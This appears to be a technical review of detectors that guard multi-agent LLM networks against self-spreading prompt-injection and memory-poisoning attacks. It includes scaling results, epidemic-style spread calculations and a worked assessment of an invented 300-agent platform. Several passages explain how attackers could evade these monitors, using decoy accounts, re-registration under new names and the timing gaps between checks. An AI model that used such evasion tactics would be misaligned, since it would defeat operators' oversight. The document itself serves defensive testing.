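The scores may still become less accurate. In a complete graph of eight agents, three of them attackers, the attackers write 43% of the messages that an honest agent reads. With three attackers among 80 agents, they write 4%. A neural network trained on the smaller graph would receive a very different mix of messages in the larger one, and only a test can show whether its scores still separate attackers from honest agents.

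### G-Safeguard on 20 to 80 agents

Wang and colleagues trained G-Safeguard on groups of eight agents and applied it unchanged to five larger groups. The table shows the percentage of agents that behaved maliciously or answered wrongly.

| Agents | Attackers (estimated) | At the start, undefended | After three rounds, undefended | After three rounds, defended | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
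| 20 | 5 | 0% | 25.9% | 0% | 100% |
| 35 | 8 | 0% | 26.7% | 3.0% | 89% |
| 50 | 10 | 0% | 23.0% | 3.5% | 85% |
| 65 | 13 | 9.6% | 50.8% | 11.5% | 77% |
| 80 | 16 | 0.3% | 22.8% | 2.2% | 90% |

Wang and colleagues don't state how many agents were attackers, so the second column is an estimate based on the decimals in their published percentages. At 65 agents, every percentage matches a whole number out of 260, as it would after five runs with 52 honest agents and 13 attackers. The same reasoning gives 20–25% attackers at the other sizes, although a few figures don't fit exactly.

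The defence prevented most of the spread at every size, with no clear decline as the network grew. The result for 65 agents looks worst partly because many agents were wrong before they had exchanged any messages. If we count only the increase from that starting point, the defence reduced it by 89%. This is fair evidence that the detector transfers from 8 agents to 80 when about a fifth of them are attackers. But there were probably only five runs per size, and the results provide little evidence about a large network with very few attackers.

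Wang and colleagues also infer that G-Safeguard can handle "constantly changing topologies", but they did not test this. They tried several patterns of links, including random ones, but within a run the only links that changed were those the defence removed. The method could accept a new set of links each round if someone supplied it. But it scores agents partly on their past messages, and a newcomer has none. An attacker that has lost its links could therefore register a new account with no message history.

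Other changes can hurt the detector more than a larger network does. Miao and colleagues measured how often it scored a random attacker above a random honest agent (the AUC, which is 50% for guessing). For attacks that planted false memories, G-Safeguard's AUC was 94–96% in their main comparison, but only 60–64% when they trained it on a different kind of attack. The underlying model matters too. In Wang and colleagues' test of attacks through tools, 29% of Claude 3.5 Haiku agents in a chain misbehaved with the defence, compared with 21% without it.

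### Three attackers among 20 agents and among 50

Miao and colleagues tested BlindGuard with 20 and 50 agents. In *INFA-GUARD*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026) did the same with a detector that distinguishes the original attackers from the agents they have infected. They did not retrain the detector for the larger groups.

| Defence | Agents | Undefended, round 1 | Undefended, round 3 | Defended, round 3 | Reduction at round 3 |
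|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlindGuard | 20 | 15.9% | 29.5% | 5.6% | 81% |
| BlindGuard | 50 | 5.7% | 20.9% | 3.8% | 82% |
| INFA-Guard | 20 | 15.1% | 20.9% | 9.1% | 56% |
| INFA-Guard | 50 | 13.3% | 17.3% | 9.2% | 47% |

In the BlindGuard test, Miao and colleagues compromised three agents whatever the group's size, so attackers made up 15% of the 20-agent group and 6% of the 50-agent group. The undefended attack success rate fell from 29.5% in the smaller group to 20.9% in the larger one, but this doesn't show that larger groups are naturally safer, because the share of attackers also fell. Keeping the share at 15% would have taken seven or eight attackers among 50 agents.

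If the percentages count only honest agents, the three attackers affected about 5 of 17 in the smaller group and about 10 of 47 in the larger one. Each attacker therefore affected about twice as many agents in the larger group, even though the percentage affected fell. With BlindGuard running, the number of affected agents also roughly doubled, from 0.9 to 1.8. These counts are approximate because some of the agents might have answered wrongly without an attack.

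BlindGuard's relative reduction was almost the same at both network sizes, which is better evidence that it scales than the low defended rates are. However, the undefended rate among 50 agents was still rising when the runs ended, from 16.3% after two rounds to 20.9% after three, so a longer test could give a different result.

INFA-Guard's relative reduction shrank from 56% to 47%. Zhou and colleagues describe the larger group as "self-healing" because its defended rate fell from 10.2% after the first round to 9.2% after the third, but a drop of one percentage point is weak evidence of that. They don't report the number of attackers in their scaling results, so readers can't separate the effect of group size from the effect of a changing share of attackers.

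*SAIGuard* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a defence that screens messages before they are delivered, in chain, tree and star networks of 20, 50 and 80 agents. This defence had the lowest attack success rate in every setting, while XG-Guard helped in some settings and was unreliable in others. Here too, the scaling results don't give the number of attackers.

Results for the same defence can also vary greatly between papers. Pan and colleagues tested XG-Guard on a dataset of poisoned documents with GPT-4o-mini agents, and found that it cut attack success from an average of 22% to 4%. Shi and colleagues used the same dataset and model but found a fall from 51% to 39%. The two teams may have counted successes differently. The difference between their results is larger than any effect of group size in the tables above, so claims about scaling should be based on comparisons of different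 sizes within one study.

### When attackers are rare

Suppose a detector catches 95% of attackers and wrongly flags 5% of honest agents. With A attackers and H honest agents, the share of its flags that are correct is

0.95 × A / (0.95 × A + 0.05 × H)

The next table applies this formula to several groups.

| Group | Attackers flagged | Honest agents flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
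| 3 attackers among 8 agents | 2.85 | 0.25 | 92% |
| 3 among 20 | 2.85 | 0.85 | 77% |
| 3 among 50 | 2.85 | 2.35 | 55% |
| 3 among 300 | 2.85 | 14.85 | 16% |
| 3 among 1,000 | 2.85 | 49.85 | 5% |
| 375 among 1,000 | 356.25 | 31.25 | 92% |

The detector is equally good in every row. Among 1,000 agents with three attackers, 19 in every 20 of its flags are wrong because there are so many honest agents to flag. The problem disappears in the last row, which has the same share of attackers as the first, so a scaling test that keeps a fifth of the agents malicious can't reveal it.

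XG-Guard reached an AUC of about 99% on several attacks in small groups. But AUC doesn't depend on how common attackers are, so that figure alone doesn't show how many honest agents XG-Guard would flag in a network of 1,000.

To keep 92% of flags correct with three attackers among 1,000 agents, the detector can wrongly flag at most about one honest agent in 4,000. By the rule of three, showing a rate this low takes about 12,000 independent checks of honest agents without a single false flag. A group of eight with three attackers has only five honest agents, so this would take 2,400 runs. It would be less work to run the detector on message logs from the real network during normal operation, without letting it cut anyone off. If real attackers are rare, the share of agents it flags gives an upper estimate of the false-flag rate.

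False flags can also accumulate. If the detector checks agents every round and permanently removes those it flags, a 5% false-flag rate would remove about 40% of honest agents within ten rounds, assuming the errors are independent. If it always flags the same unusual agents, the loss would stay at 5%, but those agents might all do the same essential job.

Miao and colleagues found that BlindGuard sometimes flagged honest agents that reasoned in an unusual style, and missed attackers that stayed on topic and raised plausible objections. This could matter more in a large network where agents do different jobs. An agent that writes off topic is suspicious when eight agents are answering the same question, but an ordinary agent may differ greatly from the average of 300 agents that include translators, programmers and accountants. BlindGuard and XG-Guard both compare agents with the whole group,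 so they may work better if operators apply them separately to each team doing similar work. But most teams would then contain no attacker, so false flags would remain a problem.

SAIGuard has a related weakness. It raises an alarm if the simulated effect of a message on any single agent exceeds a threshold, so false alarms become more likely as agents are added. With the usual threshold of three standard deviations, a normally distributed score exceeds the threshold by chance 0.135% of the time. If all agents' scores followed this pattern and were independent, a harmless message would raise an alarm 1% of the time among 8 agents, 10% among 80 and 33% among 300. Real scores are probably correlated, which would lower these figures. In one version of SAIGuard, an alarm leads to a check of individual messages, so it doesn't necessarily block anything.

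### Flagging a preset number of agents

In their main tests, BlindGuard and XG-Guard flagged the three agents with the highest scores, and there were exactly three attackers. Miao and colleagues chose this rule because some competing methods would otherwise have flagged nearly every agent. The rule is a reasonable way to compare detectors, but it supplies the number of attackers, so it doesn't test whether a detector can determine how many agents to flag.

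The rule also hides the problem of rare attackers, because a detector that always flags three agents can't make more than three false flags per check, even among 1,000 agents. In a deployed network, the same rule would cut off three honest agents when there was no attack. If 15% of 300 agents were attackers, one check would leave at least 42 of the 45 attackers connected.

Miao and colleagues also tried flagging only two agents, which guarantees that at least one of the three attackers goes unflagged. In a randomly linked group answering multiple-choice questions, the attack success rate was 41% without a defence, 27% when BlindGuard flagged three agents and 34% when it flagged two. Flagging two agents instead of three therefore removed about half of the defence's benefit.

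BlindGuard also tests a fixed score threshold in place of always flagging three agents. The threshold worked as well in some topologies but was clearly worse in others. In a star topology, for example, attacks through planted memories succeeded 15.7% of the time with the threshold and 9.3% when three agents were flagged. The threshold is closer to what an operator would use, but the BlindGuard results for 20 and 50 agents come from flagging three.

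A preset number of flags is also easy to exploit. In another test, Miao and colleagues had an attacker write something irrelevant to draw detection away from its partners. BlindGuard still reduced the damage, but it had three flags for only three attackers. An attacker with more accounts could use three as decoys in every round and keep the rest connected.

### Delay before isolation

G-Safeguard reads what agents have already written, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some agents are compromised before it identifies the attacker. This delay may not matter much in a small group, but in a larger one an attack can reach hundreds of agents in a single round.

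Isolation has the same effect on R as recovery does in the SIS model. With k contacts per round, a per-contact rate of p, and a detector that catches a compromised agent with probability c at the end of each round,

R = k × p / c

With p at 10% and c at 95%, R is 0.74 in a complete graph of eight agents, where k is 7, so the attack usually dies out. If the same agents share a forum with 300 members, k is 299 and R starts at about 31. Even a perfect detector would only lower R to about 30, because each compromised agent posts once before the detector acts. Isolating agents after a round can keep R below 1 only if k × p is below c.

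Screening messages before delivery is much more effective. If a screen stops 95% of malicious posts, one round of posting on the 300-member forum gives an R of about 1.5. Limiting each post to 150 readers would lower it to 0.75, so screening and a fan-out limit can together contain an attack that neither would stop alone. However, if the compromised agent stays connected and keeps posting, each round gives it another chance to spread the attack.

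The time between checks matters as much as the number of rounds. In the published tests, agents act in rounds and the detector runs between rounds. On a real platform, agents may answer one another within a minute while a monitor runs once an hour, so an attack could spread from agent to agent up to 60 times before the first check.

Removing the original attackers may also come too late to stop the spread. Zhou and colleagues compared treating only the attackers with treating both the attackers and the infected agents. When they treated only the attackers, attack success after three rounds was 11% higher in their memory test and 30% higher in their tool test. The INFA-Guard defence therefore looks for infected agents too.

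It does so partly by assuming that an infected agent has an attacker or another infected agent among its neighbours. If it finds an apparently infected agent with no such neighbour, it may reclassify that agent as harmless or one of its neighbours as malicious. In a network with changing links, the source of the infection may no longer be a neighbour, so this correction could clear a compromised agent or accuse an honest one.

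Computing time is less of an obstacle. BlindGuard compares every pair of agents, and the number of pairs grows from 28 with eight agents to 44,850 with 300. Miao and colleagues suggest approximations for large groups, but the software can calculate each agent's average similarity to the group exactly without comparing every pair. Once the vectors have equal length, this average equals the dot product of the agent's vector and the group's average vector, which the software needs to calculate only once. In their timing test, BlindGuard added about two seconds to three rounds that took 32 seconds.

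Collecting the messages may be harder, because these detectors need every relevant message in one place and a correct record of who read it. When OpenAI's agents improvised a message board in July 2026, a detector connected only to the planned channels would have missed what they posted there.

### What each response costs in cooperation

A defence can cut off a suspect agent, rewrite its messages, give them less weight or limit how many agents read them. Each option can also disrupt useful work.

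Cutting agents off had little effect on accuracy in small tests. Without an attack, undefended groups answered 90% of one set of questions correctly, and groups with G-Safeguard or BlindGuard answered 88–92% correctly. But every agent had the same multiple-choice question and could answer it alone, so losing three agents made little difference. Cutting off the only agent with access to a database could stop the whole job.

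Wrongly flagging a hub is especially harmful. Miao and colleagues describe a case in which BlindGuard cut off the honest hub of a star network. This happened to stop the attack, because the outer agents had no other way to reach one another. In a star of 300 agents whose hub hands out the work, the same mistake would leave 299 without instructions.

Shi and colleagues designed SAIGuard to avoid such losses by blocking or regenerating suspicious messages while leaving agents connected. Across four kinds of attack, groups of eight agents using SAIGuard completed 90% of tasks correctly, compared with 80% for groups using the best defence that isolated agents. Part of this gap must come from SAIGuard stopping more attacks, since the attack success rate was 5% with SAIGuard and 17% with the other defence. So the comparison doesn't show how much isolation itself reduced accuracy.

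INFA-Guard keeps the links between agents but replaces a suspected attacker with a copy of the agent it rates safest, including that agent's role, memory and tools. It also uses a language model to correct the replies of infected agents. Zhou and colleagues report that this increased the text that the agents' models read by 7.2% and the text they wrote by 9.3%. Replacement could do more harm in a large network with specialised agents, because a wrongly flagged specialist would lose its speciality. If the agent rated safest were compromised, copying it would spread the attack.

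Trust adjustment keeps agents connected but reduces the weight they give to suspicious neighbours. In the opinion model that Abedini and colleagues use, a single attacker in a complete graph contributes more than half of the group's final opinion if the other agents give it a share of their attention above

(N − 2)/N × (1 − ψ)/ψ

where ψ is again the share of an agent's final opinion that comes from its neighbours. With ψ at 0.8, the limit is 15% in a group of five and about 25% in a group of 300. Equal attention would give the attacker 25% in the smaller group, so its neighbours need to reduce their trust in it. In the larger group, equal attention gives it only 0.3%, and the defence mainly has to stop it from gaining far more attention than others.

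In this model, adjusting trust doesn't help against an attacker at the hub of a star, because the outer agents have nobody else to listen to. Making agents more attached to their initial beliefs would help, but they would also respond less to correct information, and Abedini and colleagues warn that it makes agreement harder. They report that adjusting trust during the discussion protects groups while preserving cooperation. However, their live groups had at most eight agents, which could judge the same neighbours round after round. In a large, changing network, two agents may meet only once, and an attacker can divide its influence among many accounts that each look unimportant.

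The drawback of limiting agents' reach has so far only been calculated. In the 32-agent example from Niu and colleagues, keeping R below 1 can leave agents with too few independent opinions to be accurate. Protective habits like those that agents on Microsoft's platform learned from one another wouldn't require cutting links, but how well they work is unknown.

### A minimum test before claiming that a defence scales

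A defence should pass at least this test before anyone claims that it scales:

1. Tune it on a small group, then fix all its settings, including the score at which it flags an agent. Don't tell it how many attackers there are.
2. Run it at three or more larger sizes, with the largest as close to the planned deployment as the budget allows. Run the same groups without the defence.
3. At each size, test with no attackers, with one, and with the same share of attackers as in the small group.
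4. Put the attacker at a hub in some runs. In others, cut off an honest hub on purpose and measure how much work the group still completes.
5. Include a kind of attack that was absent from training. Let agents join, leave and change their links during the run, and let an attacker return under a new name.
6. Record how many agents the attack compromises, what share of flags are correct, how many tasks the group completes, and how long an attacker stays active before the defence stops it.

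If a defence contains a single attacker, the number of compromised agents should stay roughly constant as the group grows. If one attacker compromises 2 of 20 agents and 30 of 300, the defence has not contained the attack, even though the rate is 10% both times. With no attackers, the defended group should complete about as much work as the undefended one at every size.

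## A worked assessment: from a five-agent test to a 300-agent platform

The company, platform and test in this example are invented. The company plans a platform on which 300 agents, all running on the same model, will do office work. Each agent will send direct messages to about six others per cycle, and all 300 will read a shared forum. A compromised agent stays compromised for about one cycle, until the company clears its memory. Only the company can add agents.

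The safety evidence comes from a test of five agents arranged in a star, with a hub connected to four outer agents. In each of 50 runs, testers compromised the hub and had it send each outer agent one message, telling it to do something harmful and pass the instruction on. The outer agent passed the instruction on in four of these 200 contacts, each in a different run. The company wants to know whether the attack could spread among 300 agents.

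### From four compromises to a range for R

The per-contact rate p is 4/200, or 2%, with an exact (Clopper-Pearson) 95% confidence interval of 0.5% to 5.0%. If a compromised agent writes one forum post per cycle, multiplying p by the number of contacts in each channel gives that channel's reproduction number R.

| Channel | Contacts per cycle | R at the lower bound | R at 2% | R at the upper bound |
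|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct messages | 6 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Forum | 299 | 1.6 | 6.0 | 15 |

The attack should therefore die out in direct messages but could spread widely on the forum. To keep R below 1 at the upper bound, the two channels together could reach at most 19 readers. Direct messages account for 6 of these, which leaves 13 readers per forum post.

The choice of interval affects whether we can conclude that the forum's R is above 1. The usual textbook formula, which assumes a bell curve, gives 0.06% to 3.9% and would put R anywhere from 0.2 to 12. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) shows that such intervals can fail badly on small samples and recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals. The Wilson interval is 0.8% to 5.0%, which, like the exact interval, puts R above 1.

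Both intervals assume independent contacts. If all four compromises had occurred in the same run, the evidence would be closer to one bad run in 50, with an interval of 0.05% to 10.6%. The forum's R could then range from 0.15 to 32, but R for direct messages would still be below 1, at 0.64 or less.

Some of the four compromises may be scoring errors. If a language model judged the transcripts and wrongly reported a compromise in 1% of harmless contacts, about two of the four reported compromises would be false. The test had only 200 contacts, so people can check them all. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, advise rechecking a judge against human readers whenever the topology, tasks or models change, so the company should repeat the check for forum posts.

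### How firm the direct-message forecast is

The direct-message forecast fails if p reaches one in six (17%), about eight times the measured rate. A stronger attack, such as the one Liang and colleagues designed to survive being passed between agents, could reach that rate, so the forecast covers only the attack in the test.

Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying a simulated failure rate by a safety factor, which should be larger the less reliably the simulation represents the real system. A factor of three raises p to 6% and R for direct messages to 0.36, which is still safe. But no factor chosen for the star would account for the forum, which has 50 times as many contacts. It makes more sense to apply the safety factor to p and count the contacts separately for each channel.

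Even if the average is six contacts, a few agents may also have many more. Suppose 290 agents have four contacts each, ten have 64, and messages go both ways. An agent with 64 contacts is then 16 times as likely to receive the attack as one with four, so an agent that receives it has about 24 other contacts on average. R is then 0.49 at the 2% rate and 1.2 at the upper bound, so the company can no longer rule out spread through direct messages.

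R depends as well on how long the company takes to clear an agent's memory. If an agent stays compromised for four cycles instead of one and contacts new agents in each, R at the upper bound also rises to 1.2.

### Tests that could overturn the forecast

The company can now test the forecast at 5, 20, 80 and 300 agents. It should first write down its predictions and the results that would prove them wrong.

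| Test | Prediction | Result that would overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| One attacker writes one forum post, at each size | 0.08, 0.4, 1.6 and 6 new compromises on average | Fewer than one at 300 agents, or far more than 15 |
| A fifth of agents are attackers (1, 4, 16 and 60), and each posts once | 2%, 8%, 28% and 70% of honest agents compromised | About 2% at every size, or close to 100% at 80 agents |
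| One attacker sends direct messages, from a random position and then from the busiest one | 0.12 new compromises from a random position, and 2% of contacts from the busiest | R of 1 or more once the testers count each agent's real contacts |
| The company replaces a fifth of the agents each cycle | Compromises end when no compromised agent is left | A clean agent becomes compromised when no other agent is |
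| A screen checks forum posts, with one attacker among 300 agents | The screen stops at least 94% of malicious posts | More than about 6% of malicious posts get through, or so many harmless ones are blocked that work suffers |

The first two tests also help show what the 2% means. If every agent gives in to one message in 50, the forum attack could eventually compromise most of the platform. If 2% of agents always give in and the rest never do, the attack stops after compromising about six agents.

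A cheaper test can distinguish these two possibilities before anyone runs 300 agents. The testers take 20 agents that resisted the attack and show each one 50 differently worded versions of it, clearing the agent's memory after each. If every message has an independent 2% chance of working, the attack will succeed at least once on about 13 of the 20. If each agent's susceptibility is fixed, it will succeed on almost none.

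If a fifth of the agents are attackers, each honest agent reads one malicious post in the five-agent test and 60 on the 300-agent platform. The predicted compromise rate therefore rises from 2% to 70%, even though p stays the same. An observed rate much higher than predicted would suggest that the posts reinforce one another.

Twenty runs of the first test at 300 agents would give 5,980 contacts and about 120 expected compromises. But all 299 agents in a run read the same post, so each run needs a different wording, and the testers should calculate uncertainty from the variation between runs. They should also recheck the judge, since a 1% false-alarm rate would add about 60 false compromises.

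Replacing agents may not stop the attack, because the company clears agents' memories but an old forum post may stay online. If 30 new agents join each cycle and each reads the posts from the last seven cycles, a post gains 210 readers and R rises from 6 to about 10. Deleting the post would then matter as much as clearing the memory of the agent that wrote it.

The 94% target comes from the upper bound, where the screen has to cut the forum's R from 15 to below 1. The testers could support that figure with 44 different malicious posts if the screen stops all of them. They should measure false alarms separately on ordinary posts, which will far outnumber malicious ones.

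Size sweeps on this scale are feasible with a small model. *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?* (2026), a study of how agents coordinate, ran groups of 8 to 512 GPT-4o-mini agents in seven topologies, for about 98,000 runs. Every run had 20 steps, regardless of group size. If a message moved one link per step, it would cross less than 4% of a 512-agent chain in that time, so a safety test may need longer runs for larger groups.

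*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) suggests fine-tuning smaller models to stand in for more expensive ones in a restricted setting. The company would first have to show that the smaller model gives in about as often as the real one in the original star.

### Two versions of the claim

Before the follow-up tests, the evidence supports this claim:

In 50 runs of a five-agent star network, with all agents running the same model, a compromised hub sent each of the other four agents one message containing a self-spreading instruction. Recipients passed it on in 4 of 200 contacts (2%; 95% interval 0.5–5%). If this rate holds on the platform, contacts are spread fairly evenly across agents, and each agent contacts about six others before its memory is cleared, the attack should die out if it spreads only through direct messages. At the same rate, it could spread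 on a forum that all 300 agents read. The test did not cover a forum, more than five agents, other attacks or models, or agents joining and leaving.

This version goes too far:

> Our agents resisted 98% of self-spreading attacks in testing, so the platform is safe to open to 300 agents.

The 98% is correct for single contacts, but readers could easily mistake it for the share of attacks that fail on the platform. On the forum, one post has 299 chances to compromise an agent, and at 2% each, at least one succeeds 99.8% of the time. The second claim also generalizes from one attack to attacks in general and omits the interval, which shows that the forum is a problem even if p is at the low end.

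We also can't conclude that each forum post will compromise six agents, because that figure assumes a post is as persuasive as a message from the hub. An outer agent may have good reason to trust its hub more than a stranger on a forum.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) lists three conditions for inferring behaviour in deployment from a test. The sample must be large enough, the test inputs must represent those in deployment, and the result must extend beyond the examples tested. The sample of 200 contacts is large enough to show that direct messages fall below the threshold for this attack, if contacts are spread evenly. But the test included no forum posts, so it fails the second condition for the forum. It also used only one attack, so it can't meet the third condition for either channel.

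### Published guidance on stating the tested range

Existing guidance covers much of this procedure, but none of the documents below requires testers to state the range of group sizes they tested. Hammond and colleagues come closest among researchers, though they don't say how to word a result from five agents. They call for studies of how well tests match real deployments, simulations of how network size and structure change the outcome, and new documentation of how AI systems depend on one another.

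Yang and colleagues more specifically want researchers to state, for each result, which of eight features of the system varied, such as its topology, shared memory or membership. Group size isn't one of the eight, although they recorded in their audit how many evaluations report it. They also recommend comparing the group with a single agent where that makes sense. Only six of the 21 evaluations that needed this comparison made it. In the invented case, testers could put the same instruction on a web page and show it to a single agent. If that agent also followed it 2% of the time, the attack probably wouldn't depend on trust between agents.

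*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) proposes that every evaluation of agents report six things, including the exact model, the surrounding software, the state of the environment and repeated trials. A description of the software would include sub-agents, but the number of interacting agents is not a separate item.

Two reports for the Australian government give advice on scaling up. Reid and colleagues (2025) recommend moving from simulations to isolated tests, then to a limited pilot, and finally to monitored deployment. They also recommend varying the number of agents to look for tipping points. In *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) advise starting with few agents and adding complexity slowly. They describe a wide gap between what testers evaluate and what happens in deployment, and say that new standards are needed to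 close it. The sweep from 5 to 300 agents follows the same advice, but adds a falsifiable prediction at each size.

Some developers voluntarily state the range they tested. *MASEval* (2026), a paper presenting software for evaluating groups of agents, reports tests with up to five agents and states that larger systems remain unexplored. A safety result could include a similar statement that also covers channels, attackers and membership.

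*Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, a government announcement from MDDI, says guidelines for testing agent applications are in development. In the United States, the standards agency NIST is developing voluntary guidelines for AI agents.

### When to test again

A claim with a stated range also shows when it has expired. For the invented platform, any of these changes should trigger a new test:

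| Change | Why the old result may no longer hold | What to measure again |
|---|---|---|
| A new channel, such as a shared folder | Contacts can multiply without any new agents | Readers per message, and p in that channel |
| Open registration | An attacker can add accounts, and the company can't clear the memory of outsiders' agents | Attackers' share of contacts, and how long agents stay compromised |
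| A new model, even for some agents | The 2% rate describes the old model | p within each model and in both directions between them |
| Growth beyond the largest size tested | Forum posts gain readers, and agents have more to read | Contacts per agent, and p at the new size |
| New instructions, tools or memory rules | Agents may respond differently or stay compromised longer | p, and the time until recovery |

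Open registration changes the most. If an attacker opened ten accounts and each posted once, an honest agent's chance of being compromised would rise from 2% to 18%. The platform would also no longer be under what Reid and colleagues call "singular governance", where one organisation controls every agent, so some of the company's safeguards would need other organisations' cooperation.

Replacing the model for even some agents can require a new test. *Emergence World* (2026) warns that a model judged safe on its own may behave unsafely in a population of agents from several developers, and recommends testing representative mixtures.

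IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, recommends deciding in advance which changes trigger a review. Its examples include model updates, modified tools, a shift to a new domain and unusual behaviour. They don't include a new channel, open registration or growth in the number of agents, any of which can raise R even if no agent's behaviour changes.

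The company can also set a trigger for when any agent contacts more than 19 others before its memory is cleared. At the upper bound, R for that agent could be above 1 even if the platform never grows beyond 300 agents.
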